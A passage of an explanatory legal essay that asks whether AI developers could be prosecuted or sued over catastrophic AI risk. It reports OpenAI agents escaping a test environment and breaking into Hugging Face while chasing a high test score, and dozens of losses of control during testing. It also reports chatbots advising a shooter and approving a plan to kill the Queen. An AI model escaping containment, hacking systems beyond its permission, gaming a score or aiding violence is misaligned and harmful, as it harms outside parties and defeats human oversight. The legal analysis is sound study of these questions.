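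The defence would answer that legislators added permits by name because the general words did not cover them. The clause on risk also refers to dangerous means "listed" in the previous clause, which does not mention software. Pennsylvania's courts must interpret criminal statutes strictly against the prosecution. In *Bond*, the Supreme Court refused to apply a weapons law to chemicals that fitted its literal definition.

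No court seems to have decided whether software counts. The pier case makes the prosecutor's reading defensible, and her best chance would be a case about a model that could act on the physical world, for example by running a chemical plant.

The nearest precedent for stretching the law this way is a proposal about climate change. Aaron Regunberg of the nonprofit Public Citizen co-wrote a law review article arguing that Pennsylvania could prosecute fossil fuel companies for causing or risking a catastrophe, because they had long known what their products would do. The article relies on the pier case. Several litigators told The Allegheny Front that prosecutors might be hard to persuade, and none of the more than 2,000 climate cases filed in the United States had used a criminal statute. Regunberg said he had been discussing the idea with county prosecutors and state attorneys general.

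### A training run in Pennsylvania

The chief executive in the earlier example believes there is a one-in-ten chance that her next model will escape and kill everyone. Suppose she orders a training run in a data centre outside Pittsburgh, and the day after it starts, the district attorney charges her with reckless endangerment and risking a catastrophe. Pennsylvania can prosecute because the run takes place there, even if she gave the order from California.

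Both crimes require an act, and starting the run is one. The parties would dispute whether that act endangered anyone. The prosecutor would stress that the statute covers conduct that "may place" someone in danger, and compare the run to the warning shot in Philadelphia. A one-in-ten chance of death is far higher than the risk to the woman's neighbours, and here everyone in the state faces it.

The defence should win the argument that there is no present ability to inflict harm on Tuesday, because the model is then a collection of almost random numbers that cannot write a sentence, and nobody could hurt anyone with it. The prosecutor might compare the chief executive to someone who lights a long fuse, which is dangerous from the moment it starts to burn. But a fuse leads to a bomb that already exists, whereas a dangerous model would take months to build, during which the company could test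 it and stop.

For the catastrophe charge, the prosecutor would also have to prove a risk of widespread injury or damage. Courts have applied that requirement strictly. In one case, judges cleared a man who had stored a drum of flammable acetone, stopped up with towels, near a heater, partly because a fire would have endangered only his own house. Human extinction would be widespread enough, so the dispute would be about how likely it was.

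In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Aaron M. McCoy* (2018), Judge Bowes discussed how much the probability of harm matters. The defendant was growing marijuana in a closet lined with tinfoil, using a lamp plugged into ordinary extension cords, and a fire expert called the arrangement an extreme hazard. The prosecution argued that the damage such a fire would do mattered, not how often such fires happen. Bowes thought a fire could have spread to the building next door, about six feet away, but would not call the man reckless, because only a few of the at least 4,500 fires the expert had investigated involved growing marijuana. Bowes also doubted that a lamp and some extension cords were a dangerous means. The other two judges cleared the man because they did not think a fire would have caused widespread damage.

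Bowes' reasoning would help the AI company. No AI system has caused an extinction, so the prosecutor would have no statistics. Her evidence would be expert opinion, test results and the chief executive's own estimate of one in ten. She could compare that evidence to the expert's warning in the pier case, but part of that pier had collapsed six years earlier, engineers understand why piers fail, and the expert predicted a collapse that same evening. An AI expert could not say nearly as precisely when the model would escape.

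She would then have to prove that software is a dangerous means, and that the chief executive's recklessness was conscious and her risk unjustifiable.

### Training, internal use and release

The charge on Tuesday comes too early, but the danger might arise before the run ends. Developers save copies of a model during training and test what the copies can do. If a copy from the third month could already hack into other companies' computers, the prosecutor could argue that the danger existed by then. She might charge the whole run as one course of conduct, since the judges in the pier case considered years of patching and delay together. She would still need to show that the danger had become real by the time she brought the charge.

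Her case would improve once the company started using the finished model internally. It might give the model access to its computer systems and let it work for days without supervision, while still telling the public that it had released nothing. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that a few weeks earlier a large group of AI systems at OpenAI had broken out of a secure environment and attacked another company without human oversight. The damage was small, but an incident like that would be stronger evidence in court of a model's present ability to escape than any number of expert predictions, though it would not show that the model could kill anyone.

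Releasing a model adds the risk that strangers will misuse it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't take them back, so the danger would be hard to undo. The company would argue that only a criminal who misused the model would be responsible. A release would be easier to prosecute than a training run because prosecutors could test the same model and show the jury what it does.

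Leahy wants governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", just as they ban private companies from building nuclear bombs. Under such a law, as under France's cloning offence, prosecutors would not have to prove any danger. But the legislature would have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a company to know when it was about to break the law.

### Could a prosecutor win?

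Krueger, who is not a lawyer, thinks a prosecutor could win an endangerment case against an AI company if the facts about AI and its risks were widely known and accepted, but says that several people who seemed to know more about the subject than he did were pessimistic. As he understands it, American law tends not to rely on speculation about what might kill people, and is mostly used to stop conduct that closely resembles something that has already killed.

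The outcome would then depend on how broadly a judge described the earlier cases. If it is a crime to endanger a passenger by fleeing the police in a car, it is surely a crime to do so in a van, and probably in a boat. Krueger would describe the relevant crime as careless work on something people's lives depend on, such as building a bridge out of poor materials, and he thinks AI companies fit that description. He would also point to deaths that chatbots have already contributed to, and compare an AI system its developer cannot control to a dangerous pet whose owner does not restrain it.

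The pier case supports part of this argument, because the nightclub's owners were prosecuted for neglecting a structure that people's lives depended on. The deaths that have already occurred would help less. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because ChatGPT was used to help plan a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. That case concerns a chatbot's answers to a murderer, and a company could be guilty of a crime there without having created any risk of losing control of a model. Krueger's comparison with the pet would be stronger if the prosecutor could show that the animal had already escaped once, so the break-out that Leahy described would be better evidence than the shooting.

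### England, Canada and France

Krueger also suggests bringing a case in another country. In England and Wales, section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 makes it an offence to do something that "creates a risk of, or causes, serious harm to the public". The person must intend that result or be reckless about it. Serious harm includes death, injury and disease, and the prosecutor does not have to identify a dangerous means. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A company could defend itself by proving that it had a reasonable excuse, and it would probably cite medical research and jobs.

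On paper this law fits better than any other in this section, and it reaches Google DeepMind, but prosecutors have used it prominently against protesters. In July 2024 a judge sent five climate activists to prison for four or five years for conspiring to block the M25 motorway around London, though an appeal court later shortened some sentences. An English court would have to decide how real a risk must be, and could borrow something like the American distinction between a loaded gun and an empty one.

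Canada's offence of common nuisance covers anyone who endangers the lives, safety or health of the public through an unlawful act or a failure to perform a legal duty. The maximum sentence is two years. In *R v Thornton*, a man gave blood to the Red Cross although he knew he had tested positive for HIV. The Red Cross's screening caught the infected blood, so nobody received it, but the courts upheld his conviction. Ontario's Court of Appeal reasoned that when the possible harm is catastrophic, a person endangers the public even if the chance of that harm is slight. This is close to the opposite of Bowes' approach, and it is by far the most helpful judicial reasoning for anyone who wants to prosecute an AI developer.

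In R v Thornton, the Supreme Court of Canada found the legal duty in a section of the Criminal Code that requires reasonable care from anyone who undertakes to give medical treatment or do another lawful act that may endanger life. A Canadian prosecutor could argue that training a frontier model is such an act. The developer would say that it had taken reasonable care, and that Thornton knew his blood was infected, whereas nobody knows that a new model is dangerous.

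French law is less promising. Article 223-1 of the penal code punishes with up to a year in prison anyone who directly exposes someone else to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability. The person must also have deliberately broken a particular safety duty imposed by law or regulation. This requirement defeated one charge against the cement company Lafarge, which had kept a factory running in Syria during the civil war while its local employees risked kidnapping. In January 2024 France's highest criminal court dropped the endangerment charge because the French workplace safety rules did not apply to those employees.

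A French prosecutor might look for the duty in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But French judges expect a rule that prescribes a specific precaution, and the Act largely lets companies choose their own. The risk would also have to be immediate, which would rule out most training runs.

### Protesters who pleaded necessity

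A defendant has already put a version of the argument about AI and imminent danger to a San Francisco jury. On 22 February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused. Prosecutors charged one of them, a retired engineering teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly.

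Kaufmyn argued necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. Stop AI had announced the same plea for two other members after earlier blockades, but Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), requires the defendant to prove that:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else;
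- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- she did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
- she actually believed that her act was necessary;
- a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The federal version in the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* requires the defendant to have reasonably acted "to prevent imminent harm". Under either version, a protester who expects a catastrophe in five years would have serious difficulty using the defense.

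Kaufmyn's lawyer subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her that developers should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees. The jury rejected the necessity argument and convicted her in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, which does not report whether the judge gave the jurors the formal instruction. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail and had to serve seven. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the business interference charge on First Amendment grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

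AI companies can't learn much about their own legal risk from the verdict. Jurors could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted Kaufmyn, because she could have protested from the sidewalk or lobbied politicians. A prosecutor who charged a developer with endangerment would not have to prove an emergency or a lack of alternatives. But the prosecutor would have to meet the criminal standard of proof, which is higher than the civil standard Kaufmyn had to meet to prove necessity.

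## What would a prosecutor have to prove about the developer's state of mind, and who could be charged?

A prosecutor in Pittsburgh who had proved that a training run was dangerous would still have to prove that the chief executive was reckless. Pennsylvania's definition of recklessness closely follows the Model Penal Code, so the prosecutor would have to show that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, that the chief executive knew about it, and that going ahead was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved.

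Prosecutors often fail because they can't prove that the defendant knew of the danger, as in the case of the man whose handgun went off in his bedroom. Against an AI developer, this would probably be the easiest part of the case to prove, because the people who run these companies have described the danger in public for years.

### What the executives have said

In 2015, a few months before OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Sam Altman told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In January 2023 Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". That May, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority.

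Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to Boston 25 News. In 2025 Amodei said there was a 1 in 4 chance that AI would go "really, really badly" and a 3 in 4 chance that it would go well.

When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

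When CNN then asked Amodei for a number, he replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but declined to give a percentage because it made the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he called the chance of something going wrong "very low" if the world takes the right path and higher if it doesn't.

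A prosecutor can generally use a defendant's own words against her. Anthropic's share filing, which mentions "existential risks", would be better evidence than an interview, because securities law requires the chief executive and most of the directors to sign it. The defence would answer that lawyers write these filings and list every conceivable risk. Coxon also says that executives choose sensible phrases for the press but "express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A prosecutor would want Coxon to repeat that under oath, with names and dates.

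None of this would prove that the danger exists. An executive who wrongly believed AI was dangerous could argue that, like Mary Trowbridge with her unloaded BB gun, she had endangered nobody. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", which the defence would read to the jury.

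The statements are also broad. "Really, really badly" could include a dictatorship or mass unemployment, and Amodei's 1 in 4 and Hubinger's 10% estimates cover AI as a whole, including models that other companies may build. The prosecutor has to show that the chief executive knew of a substantial risk from her own company's training run, so a memo about that model, or test results she had read, would be stronger evidence than any interview.

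A California case shows how earlier incidents and warnings can be strong evidence of a defendant's state of mind. Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. People had told her to muzzle them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that, for murder, the state's Supreme Court held it was enough that she knew she was endangering someone's life, even if she didn't know that a death was highly probable.

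California's civil complaint against OpenAI describes a similar record. It alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI could reply that those incidents involved computers and killed nobody, whereas a dog that bites one neighbour obviously might kill another.

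An executive who sincerely believes there is no danger is not reckless, even if her belief is unreasonable. She is at most negligent, and the endangerment offences in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and New York require more than negligence. The rule therefore favours companies whose leaders dismiss the risk over those whose leaders voice concern about it, and a cautious lawyer might advise concerned leaders to stop discussing it. Cancelling safety tests would be a worse idea, because courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it.

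### How large is each person's risk?

If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of the event. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore a 1% chance of death for anyone the prosecutor names as the victim. By contrast, if a gunman is certain to kill five people at random in a crowd of 50,000, each person there has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying.

The defence would ask how much of the risk comes from this company. Suppose, based on Hubinger's estimate, that the chance of extinction over a decade is 10%. For illustration, suppose also that this risk comes equally from five companies acting independently, that each carries out ten equally dangerous training runs, and that if one company cancelled a run, its rivals would recreate nine-tenths of the danger.

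| What counts | Risk to each person | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All AI development over the decade | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| One company's ten runs | 2.1% | 1 in 48 |
| One run | 0.21% | 1 in 475 |
| One run, minus the danger rivals would have created anyway | 0.021% | 1 in 4,750 |

The Code sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, but drunk driving offers a comparison. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that American adults drove after drinking too much about 127 million times in 2020. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed 11,654 people that year, or about one for every 11,000 trips. Even the smallest figure in the table is more than twice as high, and it is the risk to each person, not the risk that anyone dies. But the drunk-driving figure is based on a count of deaths, and nobody can check the 10% that way.

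A court would probably accept dividing the danger by company and by run, since that only removes danger that other acts create, though the prosecutor could charge all ten runs as one course of conduct. The last row is more doubtful because it subtracts harm that the company's rivals would have done, and courts rarely allow that. For example, a man who sells poison to a murderer can't defend himself by saying that another shop sells it too.

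### Benefits, safety work and rivals

A risk can be large and still justified. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who knows an operation will probably kill the patient but reasonably thinks the patient has no better chance. The jury decides whether a risk was worth taking, even if the defendant sincerely believed it was.

The chief executive would say that AI will cure diseases and make people richer. If only lives count, those benefits would have to be large to outweigh a 1% chance of extinction, which amounts to 83 million expected deaths in a population of about 8.3 billion. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so AI medicine would have to prevent a tenth of those deaths for more than thirteen years to prevent as many deaths as the risk is expected to cause.

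The more important comparison is with a slower and safer way of getting the same cures. If AI could prevent 6.2 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300. In a September 2026 essay quoted by International Business Times, Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models and added, "Progress will still seem fast". A prosecutor would present that as an admission that most of the benefits would survive the delay.

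The surgeon's patient also agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it. The bus driver might benefit from AI medicine too, but nobody asked her to accept the risk.

Safety work is a better defence, because it bears on whether the company disregarded the risk. But a drunk driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be reckless, and a developer's precautions must likewise reduce the danger enough that going ahead is no longer a gross deviation. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers who advise companies on criminal exposure, tell AI developers to record the reasons for every decision to reduce a safeguard, since "a documented risk analysis can be an effective defense". That record would help a developer that followed its own analysis. It would also prove that the company knew about the danger, which could be ruinous if the company had overruled the analysis.

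Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lends some support to the argument that others would build these systems anyway. He says no slowdown will happen, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. If he is right, a company that stopped on its own would give up its profits and hardly change the odds of extinction. A careful company could add that its withdrawal would leave development to careless ones.

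This argument is strongest on the question of gross deviation. A jury might see several companies doing the same thing, encouraged by a President who wants to stay ahead of China, and wonder what standard the defendant had deviated from. But the Code's standard is a law-abiding person, not the average competitor. Drivers who race each other through a town are all reckless, and none of them can use the others' conduct as an excuse. Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so a prosecutor could also ask why each company was still racing.

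The Code has a general defence for people who break the law to avoid a greater evil, but defendants charged with recklessness cannot use it if they recklessly helped create the situation that forced the choice. The prosecutor would say that the leading developers created that situation by starting the race they now complain about.

### Why attempted murder does not fit

Attempted murder carries far longer sentences than endangerment, but under the Model Penal Code a reckless defendant is not guilty of it. The same is generally true in states that have not adopted the Code. If Knoller's neighbour had survived, Knoller could not have been guilty of attempted murder, even with the same state of mind, because California requires intent to kill for attempted murder but not for murder. A developer who knowingly endangers lives could in principle be charged with murder after a disaster, but before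 one, the most serious charge a prosecutor could bring on that state of mind is endangerment, in states that have that offence.

### The company

American prosecutors can charge companies as well as people. In federal court, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code is stricter for most serious crimes, because the board or a senior manager must have authorised the offence or recklessly tolerated it. Pennsylvania copied that rule. If a chief executive ordered a reckless training run, the company would be guilty under either test.

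In the best-known attempt to convict a manufacturer of recklessness, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three teenage girls died in a 1978 crash. Another vehicle had hit their Ford Pinto from behind, and the fuel tank caught fire. The prosecutors argued that Ford's executives had known about the flaw in the tank and put cost savings first. Because the state's law was new, the prosecutors had to concentrate on whether Ford should have warned owners or repaired the cars in the 41 days between the law taking effect and the crash. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

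In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower owned by the Californian utility PG&E, starting a fire that destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The judge fined it about $3.5 million and said that a person would have faced 90 years in prison. Prosecutors charged none of its executives.

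Both prosecutions followed deaths, and in both the prosecutors could explain how the equipment had failed. A prosecutor who acted early against an AI developer would have neither advantage. But she could point to executives who had described the danger on television, which the Indiana prosecutors could not do.

### Officers and engineers

To convict an executive of recklessness, a prosecutor must prove what that person knew. She can't establish a chief executive's state of mind by combining a researcher's test results with a manager's deadline. The responsible corporate officer doctrine avoids this problem for some crimes. The president of a national supermarket chain was convicted and fined $250 because rats had got into a Baltimore warehouse where the company stored food. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The prosecution had to prove only that his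 position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it or was reckless about it.

Nobody needed to fall ill from the food, so the doctrine can apply before a disaster. It can also lead to prison, as when two executives of an Iowa egg company received three-month sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. But the doctrine requires an underlying violation, and courts have mostly confined it to statutes that protect public welfare, such as the food and drug laws. No federal criminal statute of this kind covers the safety of frontier models, and the new California and New York laws rely on civil fines.

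California's Penal Code section 387, the rule on concealed dangers, applies directly to managers with real responsibility for the safety of the product or practice in question. A manager counts as knowing about a danger if she has information that would convince a reasonable person it exists, so disbelieving convincing test results would not be a defense. She must report the danger and warn employees within 15 days, or immediately if someone is at imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. A manager faces up to three years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to $1 million.

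But Section 387 does not forbid the dangerous activity itself. A developer that told the state and its own staff about an alarming test result would comply with the section and could start its next training run immediately.

Prosecutors could also charge engineers, and following the boss's orders would not excuse them. An engineer who trained a model while believing that it had a 10% chance of killing everyone would meet the awareness requirement, just as an executive would. However, most engineers don't decide whether a training run goes ahead, and prosecutors would usually prefer them as witnesses.

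The person supervising the machine can still end up as the only defendant. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Just Security, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

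Some writers want top executives to face the threat of jail. Les Leopold, in an opinion article for Common Dreams, argues that a "stay-out-of-jail motive" would produce better safeguards than self-regulation. Another Common Dreams article compares testing AI without proper safeguards to drunk driving, and points out that the companies do it for money. The comparison works as a moral argument, but AI has no equivalent of the blood alcohol limit.

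### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's April 2026 criminal investigation into OpenAI concerns a different danger, a chatbot that helps a customer commit a crime. Prosecutors had read the conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

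Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot advised Ikner on weapons and ammunition, and on when and where he would find the most people. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats of violence, its training materials and an organisational chart of its managers. The investigators will consider "who knew what, designed what or should have done more", according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect* (2026). They may charge the corporation itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

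ChatGPT is not a person, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a human being, or a company acting through human beings, had a guilty mind. The same gap appeared in the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021. He had told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had replied, "That's very wise." Krook (2026) says in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a human friend who said that would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not address the chatbot company's liability. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm, which would remove the need to prove a guilty mind.

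Aiding a crime generally requires an intention to help it succeed, and Just Security uses two American prosecutions to distinguish that intention from indifference. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution adverts and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three more. FedEx, by contrast, allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. The government dropped that case four days into the trial.

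OpenAI looks more like FedEx. It calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool that gave factual answers available elsewhere on the internet, and denies that it encouraged the attack. In a separate civil suit, it argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Uthmeier's phrase "should have done more" describes carelessness, which does not make anyone an accomplice. Manslaughter by culpable negligence might fit the facts better because it does not require a wish to help. The state would still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was close to reckless and that it caused the deaths, even though the gunman chose to kill.

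No charges against OpenAI had been reported by early December 2026. Ikner's lawyers have asked the state to hand over what the investigation has found, and his trial will begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. In September Uthmeier also announced a push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may doubt that current law is enough, though a prosecutor can want a stronger law and still think he could win without it.

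The same doctrine would apply to an AI system that helped a customer make a biological weapon. According to Business Today, Anthropic found more than five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 of people using its Claude models to support biological weapons development, but not enough evidence to prove that they planned an attack. Knowing about such a customer would not by itself make a company an accomplice. The company would face more legal risk under the federal weapons statutes, some of which punish knowing assistance.

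### Hacking without a human hacker

Computer crime is different because the prohibited act has already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and a prosecutor did not need to estimate the odds of extinction to see that a computer had been entered without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

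Replacing employees with AI agents changes the legal result, however. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil notes that a company is liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work, but that an AI system is not legally an employee. A nightclub, for example, is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable if courts treated the agents like employees, because they were pursuing the goal it had set them, a high test score.

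Cohen and colleagues see a way around this in section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Act, which covers a person who intentionally gains unauthorised access and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it connected to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* likewise says that a person cannot hack someone negligently.

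Their main precedent has the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed far more computers than he expected. In 1991 an appeal court upheld his conviction, although he had not meant to do damage. But Morris had written his program to get into computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI designed its test to keep the agents contained.

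Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks the first company whose agents escaped could say it had not known they could do that, but that after several incidents no company can still say so.

Kajunju's argument is stronger on knowledge than on intent. A company that has had more than 80 lapses and runs thousands more tests may be practically certain that at least one agent will escape. Courts have been reluctant to convict on that kind of statistical certainty, since a firm that builds enough skyscrapers also knows that some workers will die. In 1986 Congress also changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in parts of the Act to spare people who accessed a computer by mistake.

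Ryan Calo, another law professor, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Calo says the company would have to be at least reckless, which Calo describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge than to its definition of recklessness, so a hacking law that required only recklessness would cover more companies than Calo's description suggests.

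California's hacking statute may be easier to use. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone to access it, and a nonprofit is relying on it in a civil suit over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". That law applies only in civil cases, so a criminal defendant could still make this argument.

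An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but a President can't remove an element from a crime that Congress has defined. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may have to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The bill could apply only to break-ins that happen after it becomes law.

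## Do negligence and product liability apply before anyone is injured?

Suppose a woman who lives a mile from the Pittsburgh data centre doesn't want to wait for the district attorney and sues the developer for negligence while the model is still training. Her main evidence is the chief executive's own estimate that the model has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. She has to prove duty, breach, injury and causation, and she can make a respectable case on the first two.

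Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people it has never done business with. A chief executive who has predicted that everyone will die can hardly argue that those people's deaths were unforeseeable.

Negligence law mostly doesn't review the decision to train a model, so to show breach the neighbour has to point to precautions the company failed to take, such as disconnecting the model from the internet during tests or running a safety check that its rivals carry out. Courts generally treat a departure from industry standards as strong evidence of negligence.

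Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, worries that a company that does all the usual testing will probably escape liability, even if its engineers know that the safeguards won't hold. American courts can, however, find a company negligent for following its industry's usual practice if that practice is too lax. In 1932 a federal appeal court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although hardly any tugboat owners supplied them. But radios existed and were cheap. Nobody sells a reliable method of controlling an AI system more capable than its makers, so a plaintiff might struggle to identify a safeguard the developer should have used.

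Her claim fails for lack of injury and causation, as would a claim by the woman the drunk driver nearly hit. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court endorsed the maxim "Proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do."

The neighbour could argue that the risk is itself an injury. If a court valued her life at $10 million, a one-in-ten chance of losing it would be worth $1 million. But each of Pennsylvania's roughly 13 million residents would have the same claim, totalling about $13 trillion. They would be compensated for a disaster that might never happen, and the money would be useless to them if the model did kill everyone. American courts normally avoid this problem by waiting until harm occurs before awarding damages.

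### Tests, fear and the cost of precautions

Courts have relaxed the rule in some cases where an injury may stay hidden for years. In 1975 an American military plane evacuating Vietnamese orphans crashed near Saigon, and many of the surviving children might have had undiagnosed brain damage. In 1984 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order requiring Lockheed, the plane's manufacturer, to pay for their examinations before anyone had proved that a particular child needed treatment.

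Some states have extended this idea, known as medical monitoring, to people who have breathed or swallowed something poisonous. West Virginia's highest court allows such claims without any present illness, while Alabama's and Michigan's have refused them. Even in West Virginia, the neighbour would need a medical test that could catch her illness early, and no such test can detect that an AI system will later kill someone. A lawyer might instead ask the developer to pay for independent experts to monitor the model, but courts award the cost of examining the plaintiff, not the defendant's property.

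At least in California, people can sometimes recover damages for fear of a future injury. The tyre maker Firestone sent toxic waste to a landfill near Salinas, and chemicals got into the wells of people living nearby. They did not have cancer but feared getting it. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the state's Supreme Court held that such people can ordinarily recover damages for their fear only if reliable medical or scientific opinion shows that they will more likely than not develop the disease, so a one-in-ten chance would usually be far too low.

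The court made an exception for defendants guilty of oppression, fraud or malice, which can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A plaintiff suing such a defendant doesn't have to show that cancer is probable, only that her fear is serious, genuine and reasonable. An AI developer's public warnings would be useful evidence of conscious disregard. However, the Salinas families had already been exposed by drinking the water. The judges kept the ordinary threshold high partly because everyone encounters carcinogens daily, and at least as many people could bring a claim based on fear of AI.

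The Supreme Court has been stricter. In 1997 it held that a railway pipefitter with no symptoms could not recover damages for his distress under the federal law on railway injuries, even though he had breathed asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years.

The neighbour might also spend money to protect herself and then seek to recover it from the developer. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that judges often follow, people endangered by someone's wrongful conduct can recover what they reasonably spend to avert the harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that can break into a particular make of water-treatment controller, and a city spends $2 million replacing its controllers. The city would have a plausible claim, because the threat is specific and replacing the controllers would avert it.

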